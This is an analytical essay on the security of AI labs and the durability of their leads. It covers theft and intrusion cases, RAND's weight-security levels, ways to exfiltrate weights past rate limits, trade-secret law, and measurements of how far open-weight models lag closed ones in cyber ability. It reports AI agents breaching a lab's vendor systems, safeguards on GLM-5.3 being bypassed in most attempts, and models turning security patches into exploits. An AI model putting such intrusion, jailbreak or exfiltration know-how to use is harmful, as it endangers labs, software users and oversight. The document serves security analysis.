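The best-documented theft from an AI company involved designs for its computing systems. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said he avoided the company's checks by pasting text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. He was not accused of taking any model's weights.

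While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the documents to his own computer, so he had kept his access through almost a year of copying and for several months afterwards. But instructions for running thousands of chips are of limited use to a start-up that doesn't have that many.

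A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. In August the judge threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge upheld the theft convictions but found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but Ding still took a large amount of confidential material from one of the world's most experienced technology companies. Ding is appealing.

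Outsiders have twice gained access to a leading lab's internal discussions but, as far as is known, not to its models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from conversations about its technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed a similar intrusion at Anthropic, which it had carried out under Anthropic's programme for outside security testing. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they did not reach its source code,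 model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). Anthropic also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications. Cathedral said it had minimized its access to data. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed the draft report, thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

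If Anthropic's account is right, its models were much better protected than its office systems. Its ideas would still be exposed, because researchers discuss them in meetings and on Slack.

Also that October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of trying to record conversations. On 30 September, staff had found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

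The engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, and prosecutors have not charged him with espionage (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). In November a judge released him on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The defence said prosecutors had admitted they found no new evidence of trade-secret theft (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*). Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. So far, the case is better evidence that a device can go unnoticed in an executive meeting room for several days than that anyone used one to copy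 a platform.

No government or company has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. A theft could have gone unreported, though, because an intelligence agency that had stolen the weights would keep quiet and the victim might not know.

### Which attackers could take the weights

RAND, an American research organisation, published the standard analysis of this risk, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a lab, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware before delivery. They defined five security levels, each based on the most capable attacker it would probably stop.

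| Level | Attacker it would probably stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a malicious insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
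| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Level 3 would protect a company against most commercial thieves, but Nevo and colleagues thought a lab could not yet reach level 5 and would need government help to get there. They recommended keeping the weights in a few closely controlled places, giving fewer people access to them and restricting the programs that can read them. These measures do less to protect ideas and code, which researchers need every day.

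Labs rarely let outsiders grade them on this scale. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced protections meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. That is roughly level 3 without full protection from insiders. *AI 2027*, a forecast published a month earlier, assumed that a leading lab would be at level 2 and working towards level 3. Labs have tightened their security since then. But in November 2026 Anthropic decided to put off training its next models, partly to improve security around the weights, which suggests it did not think its existing protection was good enough for them.

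RAND also assumed human hackers when it estimated the people and money an attack would need. Cathedral's agents took less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's business systems. Chowdhary notes that Anthropic had reported Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude Code against about 30 organisations in 2025. If agents carry out most of an attack, a small group could mount one that RAND expected only from a large group. Defenders have agents too, so the net effect is uncertain.

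The size of the weights helps defenders because large files take longer to steal. Anthropic's 2025 security measures included limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, a 2-terabyte file would take 23 days to copy out, which gives the company time to notice, but 20 megabytes of code would take only 20 seconds.

A developer that sells a narrow application can set a stricter limit on outgoing data than one that sells general access. An hour of speech comes to about 9,000 words, or 50 kilobytes of text, so a service that transcribed a million hours a day would send out about 50 gigabytes. A thief who used all of that capacity would need 40 days to take a model's weights if they filled 2 terabytes. A general API that wrote a trillion tokens a day, at four bytes each, would send out 4 terabytes, enough to hide the same weights in half a day's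 traffic. The thief could shorten these times by compressing the weights, perhaps to a quarter of their size with some loss of quality, or avoid the limit by carrying out a disk. Still, the stricter limit is one way selling only applications could make the platform safer, apart from hiding what it does.

### What a contract adds

Trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, but a developer can ask customers to give up that right. The terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from reverse-engineering the models or using their answers to build competing ones. An American appeals court enforced a ban on reverse engineering in a software licence in 2003, in *Bowers v. Baystate*. Such terms also let a seller close an account without going to court, which is probably their main practical use.

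A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who trains a model on conversations that customers posted online has made no promise to the seller. The law scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in 2024 that the restrictions may be hard to enforce even against customers. A developer probably has no copyright in its model's answers, and a court may not let the developer use a contract to create a similar right.

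Sellers could also draw an argument from a 2020 appeals ruling, *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife owned a database of life-insurance prices, and the public could look up single quotes for free. Competitors used a program to collect millions of them. The court held that this could be misappropriation of the database even though each quote was public. An AI seller could make a similar case against someone who distils its model, particularly if they used fraudulent accounts. But the comparison isn't exact, because collecting a model's answers doesn't reproduce its weights in the way that collecting enough quotes reproduces the database.

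The same question arises when a customer extracts part of the platform through an application. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which sells an AI assistant for doctors, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway had used a false medical identity to gain access and then written prompts to extract the assistant's hidden instructions. Using a false identity looks like deception, which the law forbids, but extracting information through prompts looks more like reverse engineering.

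### How far the law reaches abroad

A dispute over statistical software shows that a contract can be enforceable in one country but not in another. World Programming, a British company, studied how a program made by the American company SAS behaved. Without having SAS's source code, it wrote a program that could run the scripts customers had written for SAS's. English and European courts held that this was lawful, because copyright does not cover what a program does and a licence cannot stop a lawful user from observing it. A North Carolina court found that World Programming had broken its licence and awarded SAS $79 million. In 2018 an English judge refused to enforce that award. An AI developer might face the same result if it tried to stop a European rival from studying its application.

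Trade-secret claims work better across borders, since most countries forbid the theft of trade secrets. The US statute also covers conduct abroad if someone commits part of the offence in the United States. In 2008 Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, hired Motorola engineers in Malaysia who brought thousands of confidential documents and source code with them. An appeals court held in 2024 that Motorola could claim damages for Hytera's sales around the world, because Hytera had marketed the radios at American trade shows. But Motorola did not sue until 2017, when Hytera had already been selling the radios for years.

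Manufacturers can also ask the US International Trade Commission to block imports of goods made with stolen secrets. That would not help against an AI service that Americans use over the internet, because an appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical goods, not digital transmissions.

The government can sanction people and companies that the courts can't reach. In October 2026 it sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan, along with the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related partnerships. China Money Network reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Such sanctions could deter a company that hopes to raise American money, but they would do little to deter an intelligence agency, and they can't recover documents or weights that have already left the country.

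## Measurements of how long a lead lasts

A developer can keep every secret and still lose its lead, because rivals do their own research. Several groups have measured how quickly this happens, mostly by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, since outsiders can test both and know when each was released.

### Calculating a lag

An open-weight model's lag on a test is the time from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high to the release of the open-weight model.

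Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from the results of several hard tests. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the first closed model to score as high was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months.

The 3.4-month figure doesn't show how far open models were behind the best closed model. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model that June, scored 60, and it was too early to know how long an open model would take to reach that score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that one open model was still two points short on 1 September, twelve weeks after Fable 5 came out.

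The lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a related index that keeps scores comparable over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, but was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Measuring on release day therefore gives the shortest lag. If a new open model appeared every 60 days and was always 64 days behind on arrival, the average lag over all days would be 94 days.

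Epoch AI averages the daily lag of open models over a period. In October 2025, it put the average since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points on its general index of ability. For January to May 2026, it found four months and 8 points. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. A less generous definition, requiring the open model to have the higher score, would raise the four months to six.

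### One model with five lags

The choice of test can matter as much as the definition. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), as did the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI used 70 short hacking tasks and simulated company networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

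| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber ability | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

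CAISI's figure for general ability is nearly twice the one from the Artificial Analysis index. One likely reason is that CAISI included its own unpublished programming test, in which a model rewrites a program in a different language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public test of fixing software bugs, the three models scored 75%, 87% and 81% respectively. They all scored at least 97% on one set of school maths problems, so that test could hardly show a gap.

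Other private tests give similar results. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models were about four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers may be training their models for the public tests, either deliberately or because the questions ended up in the training data. Distillation could have a similar effect if the people copying a model choose prompts that resemble those tests. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

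Some of the difference may also come from how people run private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. OpenAI also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have helped its models. Both problems would make the gap on private tests look longer than it is.

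The longer lag that AISI measured on simulated networks fits Taboga's argument that imitators do worse on long tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the 32-step attack and then stalled. But AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan, and it treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The increase in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four doesn't need this explanation, because the two figures cover different periods and differ by only one index point.

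Lags also vary by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about flat-pack furniture. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

Whether the lag appears to be shrinking or growing also depends on the tests. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that it fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the 17 benchmarks, it was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Old models are hard to place on an index like Artificial Analysis's because they do so badly on today's tests that their order is partly chance. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* avoids this problem by judging 2023 models on benchmarks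 that mattered then.

In *Prediction*, published in June 2026, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero around 3 December. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not believe this projection. The average lag across 18 separate Artificial Analysis tests had stayed just under five months for the whole period, and much of the improvement on the headline index came from coding. Raschka's measurement of 93 days dates from 3 December, the projected day.

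### The time before a model goes on sale

These figures all compare released models, so they cannot show how long a wholly withheld platform would stay ahead. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because leading labs don't always release their best models.

A lab's total lead is the time between first using a model internally and selling it, plus the time a rival then takes to match it. Public comparisons measure only the second period. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If that were typical, a public lag of four months would mean a total lead of ten months, minus the time the rival kept its own model in house.

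The two parts also affect each other. In this example with invented numbers, a rival needs five months to match a model by copying its answers once they are on sale. The rival's own research would match the model ten months after the lab finished it, whatever the lab did.

| Illustrative case | Internal use before sale | Sale to match | Total lead | Lag that a public comparison would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
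| Sold after 2 months | 2 months | 5 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| Sold after 8 months | 8 months | 2 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| Never sold | 10 months | No sale | 10 months | None |

Holding the model back for longer increases the total lead from seven months to ten, while the public lag falls from five months to two. A short public lag therefore does not prove that secrecy is failing. But withholding adds only three months, because the rival's own research takes ten months and the lead cannot last longer than that. If that research took six months, the total lead would be six months in every row and withholding would add nothing.

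The most important number is how long a rival would take to catch up through its own research alone, and nobody can observe it while the leader's model is on sale. Publicly observed lags reflect conditions in which rivals can query the leader's models, read about them and hire people who worked on them. A platform that exposed less might stay ahead for longer, or it might stay ahead no longer than usual if rivals would have caught up anyway.

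### Claude Mythos

The closest thing to a natural test began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company kept the model off general sale because it was unusually good at building exploits, which are working attacks that take advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws first.

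OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days later. CAISI tested both models with some of their safeguards switched off. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and Mythos Preview 66%. On a harder test, in which a model had to turn known flaws in Chrome into the most powerful attack it could, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. OpenAI had therefore matched Mythos Preview on the puzzles and come some way towards matching it on the Chrome test. Sixteen days is too short to train such a model in response to an announcement, so OpenAI developed these abilities independently, or nearly so.

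By late June, OpenAI's more specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

That month, some reports about GLM-5.2 also said that Chinese models had caught up. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described the model's abilities as rivalling those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about half the running cost, and cited evaluations by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, makes a narrower claim than its title. It reports that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some bug-finding tests but was behind the American companies in other areas.

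Finding a bug is easier than building an attack with it. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on CAISI's Chrome test, well under half of Mythos Preview's score, and solved 39% of the hacking puzzles. Axios also pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. The June reports were therefore right about bug-finding but misleading about overall cyber ability, which Epoch AI's index tries to measure.

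The next version, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, higher than Claude Fable 5. Z.ai thought the model dangerous enough to hold back its weights for two weeks while security partners tested it. It then released them under a licence that lets almost anyone use them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

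*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published in September, gives Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might have reasons to stress the danger of open models, but it was unflattering for Anthropic to report that a rival had nearly equalled its best-known model.

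| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the Mythos announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected defenders | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, ahead on one cyber test and behind on another | 16 |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, level in some bug-finding | 70 |
| By 23 June | GPT-5.5-Cyber leads Mythos 5 on key benchmarks | 77 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, nearly level at building exploits | 129 |
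| About 28 August | Anyone can download GLM-5.3 | About 143 |

An open model therefore came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits in less than five months, yet Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months. The discrepancy may be partly due to the date from which the lag is counted. Six to seven months before Barry published the figure on 16 October is mid-March to mid-April, which includes the Mythos announcement. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in late August instead gives late January or February, when Opus 4.6 came out. In that case, GLM-5.3 would be well behind Mythos Preview on the index as a whole but nearly equal at the important skill of building exploits, which is quite possible if its developer trained hard on that skill.

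The restriction doesn't seem to have slowed rivals much. AISI measured lags of four to seven months for cyber ability in ordinary commercial models, and the lag for Mythos Preview was 143 days, or 4.7 months. Z.ai took no longer than usual to catch up, even though it could not simply buy Mythos Preview's answers and train on them. This is only one case, and Mythos was not a secret. Anthropic had announced what the model could do and shared it with outside organisations, so rivals knew the ability was achievable. A lab that told nobody might have kept its lead longer, though OpenAI's model was almost finished by the time of Anthropic's announcement and would presumably have been released anyway.

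The restriction gave defenders time to work. Fasano and colleagues say Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models reached attackers. The figure counts vulnerabilities found, and fixing them takes longer.

### The first follower and the number of holders

The table shows two kinds of loss. For Anthropic's business, the important date was when a customer could first get something as good from a competitor, which happened within weeks for some tasks. Kantrowitz's hoarding lab would have the same problem.

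The first to match a leading model is usually another closed lab, so the lag between closed and open models overstates how long a commercial lead lasts. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on 5 February 2026 that scored within one index point of each other. Two weeks later, Google released one that scored slightly higher than both. These differences are smaller than the margin of error, so the three companies were effectively level. By the end of May, no open model in the data had reached those scores.

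For proliferation, the number of actors who eventually hold the capability matters more than who gets it second. When OpenAI matched part of what Mythos could do, the number of companies with that ability went from one to two, and both could monitor their customers and refuse requests. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the number no longer had a limit, because anyone could run the model privately. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts.

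Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 could work out the underlying flaws from those fixes and build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, had already argued that the weaker open model is more worrying than the stronger closed one, because criminals can run it where nobody is watching.

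The harm may arrive later than the capability. By early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert saw the lack of attributed attacks as a reason to doubt calls for banning open models. This evidence is early, since attackers don't announce which model they used and investigations take months.

The number of people who can run a model with a given capability also keeps growing after open weights are released. Large models need expensive chips, but smaller ones improve. According to the list in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best closed models from a year earlier or less. A developer worried about dangerous uses therefore has three dates to consider: when the first rival has the capability, when the first open model has it,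 and when the first open model that runs on ordinary hardware has it. Withholding its own platform affects only how soon these dates come, and perhaps not by much.

### How much ability a month is worth

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, argues that a constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability as progress accelerates. If ability doubles every d months, a developer with a lead of L months is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d).

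Mozilla compared open and closed models using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks a model completes about half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, and the length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the factor would be about 3. With the same lag and a doubling time of one month, it would be 21.

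Progress sped up in 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November. That is a rise of about 2.2 points a month since April. A six-month lag therefore meant a gap of about 7 points at the earlier pace and 13 at the later one. These rates are rough because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds tests.

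The argument depends on the lag staying constant in months. But a follower that also uses AI to speed up its research might instead stay a constant number of steps behind, so the lag would halve when the doubling time halves. Closed models would then stay 1.74 times ahead despite the faster pace. Mozilla's data suggest that open models were improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though Dborin's line shows that such projections may be unreliable.

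Measured in months, the lag has not clearly shrunk so far. Raschka gives release-day lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the lag looks more like a constant than one that halves when the pace of progress doubles. Followers may also lack the chips and data they need to speed up. Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that American companies had the most of both. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by continually training their models on user feedback, much as Google improved its search rankings.

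Another reply is that a larger gap in ability need not be worth more money. Mozilla says that open and closed models both work for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, so customers with such tasks can choose the cheaper one. Interconnects agrees that costs fall sharply once an open model can do a job, but adds that the best closed models keep making new, more valuable jobs possible and that many people still pay for them. A lead is therefore worth most to a developer whose products need the newest abilities, and Conjecture's transcription service did not need them.

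For dangerous capabilities, the size of the gap matters less than whether the follower is good enough to do harm. An attacker with GLM-5.3 can break into an unpatched computer even if a much better model exists. The better model helps only if defenders use it in time, which is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Faster AI would let defenders find more flaws each month, but people still have to install the fixes. As the Firefox experiment showed, publishing a fix can even help attackers who reach users before they install the update.
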